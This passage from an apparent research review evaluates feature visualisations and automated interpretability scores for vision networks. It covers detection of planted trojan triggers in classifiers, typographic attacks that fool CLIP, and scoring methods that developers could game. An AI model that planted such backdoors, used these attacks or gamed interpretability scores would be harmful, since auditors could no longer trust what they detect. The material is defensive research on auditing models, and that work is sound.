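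People can identify a fault from a visualisation only if the fault changes the visualisation. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested this condition without participants. They measured whether visualisations of 24 abnormal ResNet-50s looked unusual compared with those of 12 normal ones, which differed from each other only in the random numbers used in training.

The study tested four attribution maps and one feature visualisation, called a caricature. A caricature shows what a whole layer responds to in a photograph x. If h(x) is the list of the layer's activations, the caricature is the image x′ that maximises the product h(x′)·h(x), with the usual regularisation. The optimiser therefore strengthens whatever pattern of activations the photograph produced.

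For an abnormal network's picture z and the normal networks' pictures z₁ to z₁₂ of the same photograph, the anomaly score is

A = (average distance from z to the zᵢ) / (average distance between the zᵢ)

The distance is LPIPS, which measures how different two images look and matches human judgement fairly well. A score well above 1 means the picture is unusual. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 photographs and, for caricatures, over seven layers. They counted a network as detected if its average was higher than every normal network's.

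| What was abnormal about the training | Networks | Detected by caricatures |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the photographs | 3 | 3 |
| Training against adversarial examples | 6 | 6 |
| Photographs redrawn with other textures | 1 | 1 |
| A planted trigger | 6 | 6 |
| Class number printed on some photographs | 4 | 1 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 |
| One class missing | 3 | 0 |

Caricatures detected 17 of the 24 networks, while the attribution methods each detected between 13 and 15. The first three rows are what Denain and Steinhardt call stark anomalies. Most of these networks were noticeably less accurate, so an ordinary test would have caught them anyway. A visualisation is more valuable for the other 14, which behave normally on most photographs, and caricatures detected half of these.

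The perfect score on planted triggers depended on combining layers. No single layer revealed the triggers in more than five of the six networks, and two layers revealed none. So an auditor would have to look at many more pictures than a typical publication shows.

Denain and Steinhardt then tested whether the scores were highest for the photographs on which a network misbehaves. They compared 40 ordinary photographs with 40 problematic ones, such as photographs containing the trigger, and computed the probability that a random problematic photograph scored higher than a random ordinary one. A result between 0.4 and 0.6 is indistinguishable from chance. For planted triggers, the results were 0.69 to 0.93 with caricatures of the last of the seven layers, but mostly much weaker with the other layers. For missing classes, the results for all layers were between 0.32 and 0.67.

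The failure to detect missing classes may be due more to the networks than to the visualisations. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that leaving out one class hardly changes the features a network learns, because most features serve several classes. A network trained without labelled photographs of backpacks can still detect straps and fabric. If its hidden layers are nearly normal, then a normal-looking caricature of them is faithful, and the fault is in the output layer. A visualisation of the backpack output unit would be more likely to reveal it, but the study did not cover visualisations that start without a photograph, which Denain and Steinhardt recommend testing.

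The measure also doesn't test whether people would understand the difference. A caricature may score high because it has an unusual texture, yet not reveal that a trigger is the cause or what the trigger looks like. Casper and colleagues' survey addresses understanding but not detection, because every question concerned a class with a fault. Neither study measured how often people would report a fault in a normal network.

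### Finding triggers without looking at them

Security researchers have pursued detection on a much larger scale. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on a programme, started by the American research agency IARPA in 2020, in which teams developed software to detect whether a trained model contains a trojan. One main approach looked for statistical irregularities in the weights. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to an input that sets off the wrong behaviour. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially for larger models, though it needs a lot of computing power.

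Trigger inversion is closely related to activation maximisation, since both search for an input that produces a chosen response. Its success at detecting faults supports the idea that optimisation can expose them. But software can detect a fault without anyone recognising the trigger, for example by measuring how small a change is enough to produce the wrong output. Successful detection therefore does not show that an image of the reconstructed trigger is useful to people. The images of triggers reconstructed by TABOR helped people very little.

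Reese and colleagues add that methods that worked for one kind of model often failed for another, for example when teams moved from images to language. They describe the traditional detection methods as obsolete for large language models, partly because there are so many possible texts to search.

### How far planted faults stand for real ones

Casper and colleagues note that a planted fault may be easier to find than a real one, because planting a trojan tends to create an especially strong link between trigger and output. But their results suggest that the strength of this link is not the main problem. The style triggers worked 82% to 100% of the time and nobody could find them reliably, while the natural object triggers worked less than half the time and were the easiest to find with the best methods. The triggers that people found were things with a shape and a name. Real faults may have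 neither, so the benchmark may overestimate how useful feature visualisations are even if the planted links are no stronger than those in real faults.

Debugging tests with planted faults may also favour methods that draw recognisable objects whatever the network has learnt. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* advised teams that strongly regularised images would probably do well, since all the triggers were meaningful to people. That is good advice for this contest, but a strongly regularised method could miss a fault that depends on fine speckle or an odd mixture of colours. Casper and colleagues excluded triggers that people cannot perceive because they wanted to test tools for human oversight.

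Casper and colleagues point out that natural objects come closest to real faults. Networks trained on ImageNet already learn to associate forks with food, so associating them with cicadas is a similar kind of mistake. Reese and colleagues report that ordinary models develop exploitable shortcuts of this kind without anyone planting them. But these four faults also weaken the argument that a dataset cannot reveal the trigger. ImageNet photographs sometimes contain forks, and the network labelled about 31% of test photographs with forks as cicadas. Looking at the photographs it labelled "cicada" might have exposed the fault. The survey had no group with natural exemplars, so it cannot show that synthetic images are better than this simpler method.

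Choosing from eight options was also easier than an open search, because participants knew there was a trigger and only had to find the closest match. As with TABOR's noise, a list can make a method seem more successful than it was. Across the five entries to the secret challenge, contestants correctly named 15 of 20 triggers without any options, which partly answers this objection. But they knew which four classes to examine, so the challenge did not test the whole search. An auditor who made ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have to pick out the suspicious ones from 10,000 images, most of them of classes with nothing wrong.

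The 12 faults are a small sample, all from the same network. Having many participants makes the score for each fault precise but doesn't make the faults more representative. For robust feature-level adversaries, scores for single faults ranged from 1% to 99%. If we treat the 12 as a random sample of similar faults, the standard error of the method's 47% average is about 11 points, far more than the one or two points we would get by treating the 1,200 answers as independent. Its ten-point lead over CPPN images of the output unit has a standard error of about ten points, so a different dozen faults could reverse the order. The 25-point advantage of CPPN over Fourier images is more secure because it is more than twice its standard error.

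The two teams draw different conclusions from the simplicity of their tests. Denain and Steinhardt designed theirs to be easy. Their normal networks are unusually alike, which should make any abnormality stand out, and half of their planted triggers should have been easy to detect because the networks saw them so often in training. They argue that failing such a test is strong evidence against a method, while passing it proves little. Casper and colleagues are more cautious about failure. They call their benchmark one way of gaining evidence and say it is unclear how strongly a low score counts against a tool, because 12 faults and one style of question give only a single perspective. They later described using trojans as a "basic sanity check".

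Which view is right depends on why a method fails. If its images look the same with and without the fault, as some of the caricatures did, nobody can learn about the fault from them, and a larger survey would not help. If the images change but participants pick the wrong option, the cause may be the wording, the other options, or a trigger that ordinary people cannot name. Running both tests on the same faulty network would distinguish these cases. The questions should also include clean classes and offer "no fault" as an option, so that the experiment measures false alarms.

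## Models in place of human judges

Questions about clean classes would make such surveys larger, and experiments with people are already expensive. According to *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), the earlier comparison of nine networks cost at least $12,000 for 767 units, or about $16 per unit. Testing every unit of 835 networks this way would cost more than a billion dollars. Automated scoring is quick. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a run that scored explanations of 400 language-model neurons took 4,399 requests with a median response time of 1.15 seconds, or about ten minutes with eight requests running at once.

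A model can imitate a participant by predicting what people would answer, including their mistakes. It can also use a visualisation itself to predict an activation or find a fault, in which case the evaluation measures the model's own accuracy. Other programs calculate a score from the images without any task, as FID does for naturalness. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes several such scores, including one for how clearly a feature's example images share a theme. It compares the scores with people's judgements and reports that the scores often did better than the participants. A score can only do better than people on questions with an independent right answer, and what people find clear is not such a question. Success in this comparison therefore does not show that people find a high-scoring feature clear.

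### Automating the image-choice task

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the task that Borowski and colleagues designed. Their program measures only how much each query image looks like each set of reference images, without inferring what the unit responds to.

The measure of similarity, f, is DreamSim. It converts two images into lists of numbers with several vision networks and computes the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Its developers had adjusted it to match people's judgements of which images look alike. For a query image q and a set E of nine reference images, the program averages the similarities:

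s(q, E) = (1/9) Σ f(q, e), summed over the images e in E

It then subtracts the query's similarity to the least activating references, E⁻, from its similarity to the most activating ones, E⁺:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The strongly activating query image is q⁺ and the other is q⁻. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ((Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))/0.16), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

(The paper multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing. Since cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, p could then never exceed 0.66, yet the paper reports scores of 0.99.)

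Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.45 to the most activating references and 0.25 to the least activating ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.30 and 0.35. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.20, Δ(q⁻) is −0.05, and p is 0.83. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 pairs of query images. The researchers fitted only the constant 0.16 to human data, using 5% of the units with human scores.

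### Agreement with people

Zimmermann and colleagues had published their 130,000 responses partly so that others could develop automated measures. An earlier attempt, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used the similarity measure LPIPS and agreed with people only for the early layers of ResNet-50. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared LPIPS and a third measure, DISTS, with DreamSim, using natural exemplars as references. The table shows the correlations between the automated scores and people's scores:

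| Similarity measure | Across units | Across networks |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | about 0.5 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The researchers estimate that, with only about 30 human answers per unit, random variation would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82, so DreamSim scores close to the estimated maximum for these data.

The correlations across networks are higher but less informative, since LPIPS also reached 0.98 while predicting single units rather poorly. They also cover 14 conditions, not nine, because people did several versions of the task for two of the networks. People scored about 80% for every network in the standard version, so the harder versions probably account for much of the correlation. A measure can correlate highly by detecting when the task is hard, even if it can't rank networks of similar difficulty.

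This matters for feature visualisations because the researchers report agreement for them only across networks. They applied the same program to synthetic reference images, without changing any settings, and found a correlation of 0.95. Given how LPIPS performed, that correlation does not show that the score can identify the units whose feature visualisations help people. Correlating the existing human answers with the automated scores unit by unit would test whether it can.

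The evidence is stronger for natural exemplars, because the researchers also made predictions before collecting answers. From the untested units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest automated scores in each network as easy and the 42 with the lowest as hard. The easy units' scores averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the hard units' scores averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation in the new data was 0.85, though a sample of extreme cases tends to give a higher correlation than a random one.

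### Seventy million units

The program took about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor to score more than 70 million units from 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. GoogLeNet had also ranked high in the human comparison, but the choice of layers cast doubt on that result. The automated analysis covered every layer except the first and last, so the choice of layers does not explain GoogLeNet's rank here.

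Most of the difference between networks came from their least interpretable units. The most interpretable units had similar scores in every network, but networks with widely varying scores had a separate group of units that scored just above 0.5, close to chance. An experiment with 84 units per network could easily miss such a group or misjudge its size.

More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.54). The same trade-off appeared during training of a ResNet-50, whose average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data and then fell as accuracy improved. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. The measure may also contribute to the trend because it is based only on visual similarity. A unit that responds to musical instruments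 of every kind might be obvious to people but score badly because a drum looks nothing like a violin. The close agreement with human scores suggests that such units are rare in the nine networks people have tested, but nobody has checked the other networks.

Wider layers also scored higher, as we would expect if extra units reduce superposition. The correlation for convolutional and linear layers was 0.94, but it was based on the averages of only five groups, which hides most of the variation. In one layer of GoogLeNet, which already scored 0.91, sparse autoencoder features were no clear improvement on the original units, but in a layer of ResNet-50 they raised the average from 0.854 to as much as 0.922.

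All these findings come from natural exemplars. These require no extra computation because the program already has to rank the photographs to choose the query images, whereas each feature visualisation takes hundreds of passes through the network. In the human data, a unit's score with photographs poorly predicted its score with feature visualisations, so we can't assume the same trends would hold for feature visualisations.

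### Elimination inside the formula

The automated task has the same layout as the human one, including the least activating references that let people answer by elimination. Rearranging the formula shows that the program can do this too:

Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The first bracket measures which query looks more like the strongly activating references, and the second measures which looks more like the weakly activating ones. The two brackets count equally. In the example above, they are 0.15 and 0.10. If the strongly activating references carried no information and the first bracket were 0, p would still be 0.65.

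The score therefore inherits the shortcut, and its agreement with people's scores doesn't show otherwise, because those scores contain the shortcut too. How much the shortcut matters is an open question, but it would be easy to test. Colin and colleagues had to recruit 108 people to measure the baselines of two networks, whereas a program could measure them for all 835 by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking. The program could also drop the second bracket, but researchers would then need to validate the new score against people doing a task without elimination, such as clicking on the part of an image where a feature is active.

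A unit can also score highly without having learnt anything. The ResNet-50 scored above chance before training, apparently because many of its random units responded to colour. Colours are easy to match, so those units are understandable in the sense that the score measures. An untrained network's average is therefore a more informative baseline than 0.5 for measuring what training added.

### Written explanations scored by a language model

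Most automated scoring in 2026 uses words instead of comparing images directly. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a method from research on language models to the features of sparse autoencoders trained on vision models. It works as follows:

1. A captioning model describes each square of a four-by-four grid laid over an image.
2. A language model from the Gemma family receives the captions for five images that strongly activate a feature, together with the activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes one sentence about what the feature responds to.
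3. The same model receives this sentence and the captions for ten new images, five strongly activating and five random, and predicts the activation in each of the 160 squares.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The language model never receives the images, so a low score may be due to poor captions rather than an obscure feature. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge this and also show that the captions carry information, since shuffling them reduced the average score from 0.35 to about zero. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

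In one of their examples, a poor explanation received a high score. The language model concluded that a feature responds to green vegetation, although it had received a square of blue sky with an activation of 6 and a square of grass with an activation of only 5. In the first test image, the model predicted 9 for a patch of grass, where the activation was 5, and correctly predicted 4 for a bird. In the last image, which included open water, it predicted 0 where the activations were 1 or 2. The overall correlation between predictions and activations was still 0.76. Much of this can come from distinguishing strongly activating images from random ones, which is also all that the original image-choice task required. Correlating predictions with activations within each strongly activating image would be a harder test.

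To check the method against people, Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 participants and kept 16. They excluded those whose descriptions were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know", although "I don't know" can be an honest response to a confusing feature. The survey covered only two features, one for branches and one for water, because it took 25 minutes on average. Participants studied five images with the activations marked, described the feature, and then predicted the activations in ten new images.

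The language model's scores for 14 individual images correlated with people's at 0.62, with a 95% range from 0.13 to 0.87. Another six images were left out because the feature was inactive throughout them, so no correlation could be calculated. The result suggests that people and the model found some of the same images difficult. But the method is meant to compare features and autoencoders, and this test included only two features. Both people and the model scored higher on water than on branches, but they would agree on this order half the time by chance.

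The model also scored higher than people (0.66 against 0.51 for branches, and 0.88 against 0.63 for water). Chiaburu and colleagues count this in favour of their method. It is an advantage for describing features accurately, but the model's score may be a poor measure of what people can understand, because a feature might score well with the model and still confuse most people.

They also compared their score with others that involve no task and found hardly any agreement between them. One of these, the monosemanticity score, is supposed to be high when the images that activate a feature look alike. With aᵢ for the activation on image i, scaled from 0 to 1, and Sᵢⱼ for the similarity of two images, the paper defines it for n images as

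M = Σ aᵢaⱼSᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1)), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

As written, the formula divides by the number of pairs, not by the total weight aᵢaⱼ. A feature that is fully active on 1% of the images and inactive on the rest can therefore score no more than about 0.0001, even if those images are all identical. The formula largely measures how often a feature is active, which may be why the values were far lower than those in the paper that introduced the score. The disagreement between these two scores is weak evidence for Chiaburu and colleagues' conclusion that no single score is enough to verify interpretability, though that conclusion may well be right.

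### Matching features between models

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of automated score in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. They used an alignment score to assess whether a feature in one model corresponds to a feature in another, or whether an image feature corresponds to a text feature. The score averages two measures: how well one model's activations can be rebuilt from the other's features, and whether matching features play the same role in both.

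In the experiment with people, participants saw the images that most activated one feature and chose which of two other sets came from its counterpart. The pairing of features determined the correct answer, so the experiment measured accuracy, although it is sometimes described as a test of human preference. Participants were more likely to choose correctly for pairs with high alignment scores than for pairs with low ones (odds ratio 1.50) or for pairs from autoencoders trained without alignment (2.75). If people were right 75% of the time on the high-scoring pairs, for example, these ratios would mean they were right 67% of the time on the low-scoring pairs and 52% without alignment.

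The 95% ranges for both ratios excluded 1, so the alignment score tracks something that people can see. However, the comparison is between groups, and with an advantage of about eight points, people and the score could still disagree on many individual pairs. People could also choose correctly because two sets of images look alike, even if the features respond to different details in them.

### Models and agents as users

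When a model acts as the user, it does not need to resemble people, and the test is whether feature visualisations help it more than photographs do. Gu and colleagues came closest to running this test, but the reconstructions that slightly improved their language-model judge's accuracy were not made by activation maximisation. Zhou and colleagues had two language models rate the same synthetic images that four people rated, and the models also preferred EnergyDPS. The ratings had no right answer, and the comparison did not include natural exemplars.

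Agents can go further because they run their own experiments. MAIA, a language-model agent that investigates units in vision models, writes short programs and uses the results to revise its hypotheses. The version in *AnyBottle* (2026) can retrieve natural exemplars, generate images from a text prompt, edit images and measure a unit's activation, and must give its answer after 25 rounds. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends MAIA to look for visual attributes that a classifier relies on. Its agent can also summarise what a set of images has in common and describe the regions where a unit is active. Neither agent has a tool for activation maximisation.

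These agents do use synthetic images, but to test hypotheses they already have. An agent that suspects a unit responds to feathers can generate a feather without a bird and measure the activation. However, a text prompt can only produce what the agent has already thought of. A feature visualisation could suggest something new, as the diagonal strokes for feature 9984 did for Szokalski and Modrzejewski. A straightforward experiment would give the same agent the same planted faults with and without optimised images. Both conditions would need the same limit on rounds, because an extra tool could otherwise help just by giving the agent more attempts.

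A model can work out much of what a neuron responds to from natural images alone. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studied 643 neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys using a digital twin, a model that predicts each neuron's response to an image. For each neuron, Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that handles images and text, received the 15 most and 15 least activating of 1.2 million photographs and described what excited or suppressed the neuron. An image generator then made new pictures from these descriptions. For more than 96% of the neurons, the new pictures produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images, whereas randomly drawn photographs did so for only 10%.

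This tests the descriptions, since the new pictures could have failed to excite the neurons. The threshold is fairly easy to meet, though, because about 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs exceed the 95th percentile. A description could pass while missing whatever distinguishes the top 15 from the rest. The researchers also aligned each picture with the neuron's preferred position, size and orientation, so a description doesn't have to get these right.

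Some of the limits reported for models are already out of date. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o could not locate objects precisely enough to simulate where a neuron was active, and used a separate simulator instead. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that several models could not run MAIA properly because they wrote faulty code or lost track of the images in long prompts. Chiaburu and colleagues now expect the latest models to explain and simulate features from images without captions. An older model's failure is therefore weak evidence that the images are useless.

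### When a model's result applies to people

An auditor who plans to use a model for the whole job needs no evidence about people, only evidence that the model finds more planted faults with the visualisations than without them, and more than with natural exemplars. Such a result would also show that the images contain useful information. But it would not show that people can extract this information, since a model might pick up fine patterns that look like noise to a person.

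A model's failure is even weaker evidence about people. On the planted-fault benchmark, CLIP missed the fork that nearly all participants recognised. Models and people can also benefit from different kinds of help. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model described features from their most activating examples and then used the descriptions to classify new examples. Heatmaps of where the feature was active improved the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed examples and false alarms, by about 0.2 in early tests. Similar information about location did not help people in the 2021 occlusion experiment. The tasks were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but an aid that works for a model may not work for people.

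A model's answers can support a claim about people only if they match people's answers on the things being compared. A model used to rank units must therefore agree with people across many units, in the same task and with the same kind of reference images. The DreamSim score does so for natural exemplars in the networks where it has been compared with people. For feature visualisations, agreement has been reported only for comparisons between networks, and the caption-based score of Chiaburu and colleagues has been compared with people on only two features.

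Even if a model's scores agree well with human judgements, they may stop agreeing once developers optimise for them. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope that others will use their measure to train more interpretable networks, but warn that this could produce networks that score well and that people still can't understand. Similarly, developers of visualisation methods could adjust synthetic images until DreamSim matches them to the right photographs, perhaps by exploiting details that people don't notice. To detect this, they would have to test the new images on people, because the existing human answers concern images made before anyone tried to raise the score.

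## Predictions drawn from visualisations and tested afterwards

Researchers can also test a feature visualisation without a human or automated judge by using the image to predict how the network will respond to a new input, then measuring the response. Such cases are the strongest positive evidence for feature visualisation. They differ in how easily the prediction could have failed and in whether researchers could have made the same prediction from natural exemplars.

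### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, drew maps of what the layers of GoogLeNet respond to. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each. A program then laid out these million lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The researchers divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell, and optimised an image for each average v. With h for the activations that the image causes, the objective was

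(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖‖v‖)ⁿ

This is h·v multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v. An image can raise h·v by activating a few channels very strongly, but the cosine is high only if the image activates the channels in roughly the same proportions as v.

They also estimated how much each cell supports each class by multiplying its activations by the rate at which the class score rises with them. To compare two similar classes, they arranged the cells by the difference in support. On the map for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one image on the shark side looked like both the red stitching on a baseball and the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. If the network used the same detector for both, adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale should change the classification to "great white shark". A small baseball did change it to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it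 to "baseball".

Two other comparisons led to similar tests. A round, shiny, metallic shape distinguished scuba divers from snorkels, apparently because the network used its steam locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Noodles distinguished woks from frying pans. Adding noodles to a frying pan had a weaker effect than the other additions. This fits the map, where the noodle images lay closer to the middle.

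Carter and colleagues then tried ten such patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The network's answer changed to the intended class in about two out of five photographs. This rose to about half when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph, partly because that allowed several attempts. They also compared each patch with one of random noise, because any patch hides part of the original object. A patch showing an unrelated object would have been a useful second control, since any conspicuous object beside a whale might make the network more likely to classify it as a shark.

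The test uses an ordinary picture of a baseball, which cannot contain patterns added by the optimiser. This is an important strength because, according to Casper and colleagues, a synthetic image may affect the network through hidden patterns instead of the content people recognise in it.

Natural exemplars would probably have suggested the same tests. Each cell is an average over real photographs, and the parts of photographs averaged for the shark cell might well have shown baseballs next to sharks' mouths. Even photographs may have been unnecessary, because the support scores already linked the three cells to "steam locomotive", "baseball" and "carbonara". Someone could have read these names from a list and pasted in the objects. Carter and colleagues report that the maps revealed weaknesses they had not known to look for. This is a real success, but the maps combined images, positions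 and class names. To isolate the contribution of the images, an experimenter could give some people the full map, others a map with photographs in the cells, and others only the class names, then count how many of each group's patches worked.

### Curves without clocks

The curve detectors in GoogLeNet, the main example in *Zoom In*, are the units that researchers have tested most thoroughly. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten of them in one early layer. They divided the statement that these neurons detect curves into four claims and matched each with the evidence they found most convincing:

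| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The neurons respond to curves, not to something that accompanies curves | Optimised images |
| They respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures | Artificially drawn curves |
| They have no important second function | Photographs from every level of activation |
| Together they cover all orientations | Responses to rotated images |

The optimised images therefore support only part of the argument, but natural photographs could have misled the researchers about that part. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 379, the one they studied in most detail, show clocks. The optimised images show a curve and no clock, even when the program rewards differences between the images. Olah and colleagues claimed that optimisation can separate what causes a neuron to activate from what merely accompanies the cause, and tests with drawn curves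 confirmed that it did so here. Some of these simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The most effective ones had about the same orientation and curvature as the optimised image.

Cammarata and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation. Angles did activate them, but the activation rose as the researchers rounded the angles into curves. In the drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations, which nobody could have guessed from the optimised images.

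The evidence from photographs is more mixed. Cammarata labelled over 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations. Strong activations nearly always came from curves, but the neuron is active on only 11% of the dataset, and usually weakly. So the researchers weighted each activation level a by its contribution to the neuron's average output, a·P(a), where P(a) is the probability of that activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output.

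They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. To support this, they visualise what activated the neuron in each photograph, and the results show subtle curves in many that Cammarata had labelled as having none. He may well have missed some, since looking at hundreds of curves gave him afterimages. But a visualisation optimised to show what excited a curve detector will tend to show curves, so it isn't independent evidence that the photograph contains a curve. A second person could label enlarged versions of the same photographs instead.

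Photographs were more informative than other evidence for a unit in the next layer. The unit seemed to detect upward curves, but it also responded to curves at two other angles. The researchers could not explain this until they looked at the photographs that strongly activated the unit, which showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Studying a unit with only one kind of image therefore risks a mistake that the other kind would have revealed.

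An image can also be faithful without making the unit fully understandable. The optimised images for curve detectors contain short lines at right angles to the curve, a pattern Cammarata and colleagues call combing. It occurs in many models. They mention that another team found a similar shape among the most activating images for a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex. They suggest several explanations, including wheel spokes, the markings on clocks and a side effect of how the network computes curves, but do not clearly favour any of them.

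Later work supports their account. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), curve neurons with weights set by hand responded much as the original neurons do to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations. The original neurons left two large gaps in the range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoder features include curve detectors that fill earlier gaps. The claim that curve detectors cover all orientations therefore seems to fit the network's features better than its individual neurons.

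Cammarata and colleagues say that the basics of these curve-detecting neurons were clear at first glance, but they spent months on the neurons rather than the week they had expected. They chose curves partly because curves are easy to draw. Their results show that a first impression from an optimised image can hold up under demanding tests, but units that respond to something harder to draw might be harder to interpret.

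### Words that change CLIP's answer

Some neurons in CLIP respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one that responds to Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the word "spider". If a word and an object activate the same neuron, writing the word on a photograph might make CLIP classify the photograph as that object.

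To test this, the researchers printed a piece of text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often CLIP's top answer became the intended class. They found some of the texts by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to writing, and others by trying short ImageNet class names. These are four of the results in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*:

| Text | Intended class | How the researchers found it | Success |
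|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | Inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | Trying class names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | Inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

The text changed less than a tenth of the pixels. Inspecting the neurons was clearly useful because it led to three texts that the other search could not have found, since none of them is an ImageNet class name.

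It is much less clear that feature visualisation deserves the credit. The researchers examined each neuron with optimised images, natural exemplars and the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures. They could have got "trash" from the list of words alone. According to Goh and colleagues' list of contributions, two of them discovered the Spider-Man neuron in the natural exemplars. Another, Alec Radford, first noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and proposed the attacks when the team discovered that it used text to classify images. In this case, the main idea did come from natural images.

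One of the study's most careful tests also began with photographs. While labelling about 650 images to understand a neuron for Donald Trump, the researchers noticed that four pictures related to black and gay rights had strongly negative activations. They then searched the web for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each without looking at the activations, so they could not pick images to fit their hypothesis. These images reliably produced activations about three to six standard deviations below zero. The same procedure would work for a hypothesis drawn from an optimised image.

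A successful attack does not show which part of the network was responsible. OpenAI, where the team worked, attributes the piggy bank result to a "finance neuron" that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. A direct test would hold that neuron at its usual value and check whether the attack still worked. More recently, in *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues traced the effect of text in CLIP's vision transformers to specific attention heads, the components that move information between image patches. They found that heads in the later layers causally extract and pass on information about text, and used this to build a defence. This supports the general claim that CLIP reads text in images, but not the role of any neuron that Goh and colleagues visualised.

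### Optimised images shown to living brains

Neuroscientists cannot compute gradients through a living brain, but they can train a model to predict how a cell or region responds to images, apply activation maximisation to the model, and show the resulting image to an animal or a person. The model's prediction could easily fail this test, because the optimised image may exploit errors in the model. The very strong response to synthetic faces that Bladon and Bent reported was only a model's prediction.

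In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) recorded from V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, in macaque monkeys. Their synthetic images pushed the activity of targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels. The researchers could also control several sites independently, though not perfectly, even when those sites responded to overlapping parts of the visual field. This is harder than exciting a single site, because a change that excites one site may well excite its neighbours too.

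Optimised images drove cells more strongly than natural ones did. The size of the advantage depends on which photographs are used for comparison, and an animal can view only a limited number in an experiment. Searching a million photographs, which is routine for an artificial network, might find some that excite a site more than those the monkeys saw.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, tried the method on people. They used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Six people had watched two hours of film clips in the scanner, five of them for earlier research. From these recordings, Shinkle and Lescroart trained a regression to predict each voxel's response from about 78,000 activations of the image classifier Inception V3. For an image x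 with activations f(x), they then maximised

s(x) = β·f(x)

Here β denotes the regression weights for a voxel or region minus the average weights for the voxels or regions being compared. Subtracting the average is meant to make the image show what sets one part of the visual cortex apart, since many parts respond to the same things.

For voxels in V2, an early visual area, the images had high-contrast patches at the positions expected from earlier research. For example, images for voxels in the upper part of V2 in the left hemisphere had patches at the lower right. This is good evidence that the images are faithful, since a patch in the wrong place would have been an obvious failure.

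The researchers then made images for five whole regions and showed them to two people whose responses they had modelled. They also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed these to four others. The table shows where a region responded significantly more to its own images than to images made for the other regions:

| Region and what it is known for | Person 1 | Person 2 | Four other people |
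|---|---|---|---|
| V3, simple visual patterns | No | No | Yes |
| LO, objects | No | No | No |
| FFA, faces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EBA, bodies | Yes | No | Yes |
| RSC, scenes | Yes | No | No |

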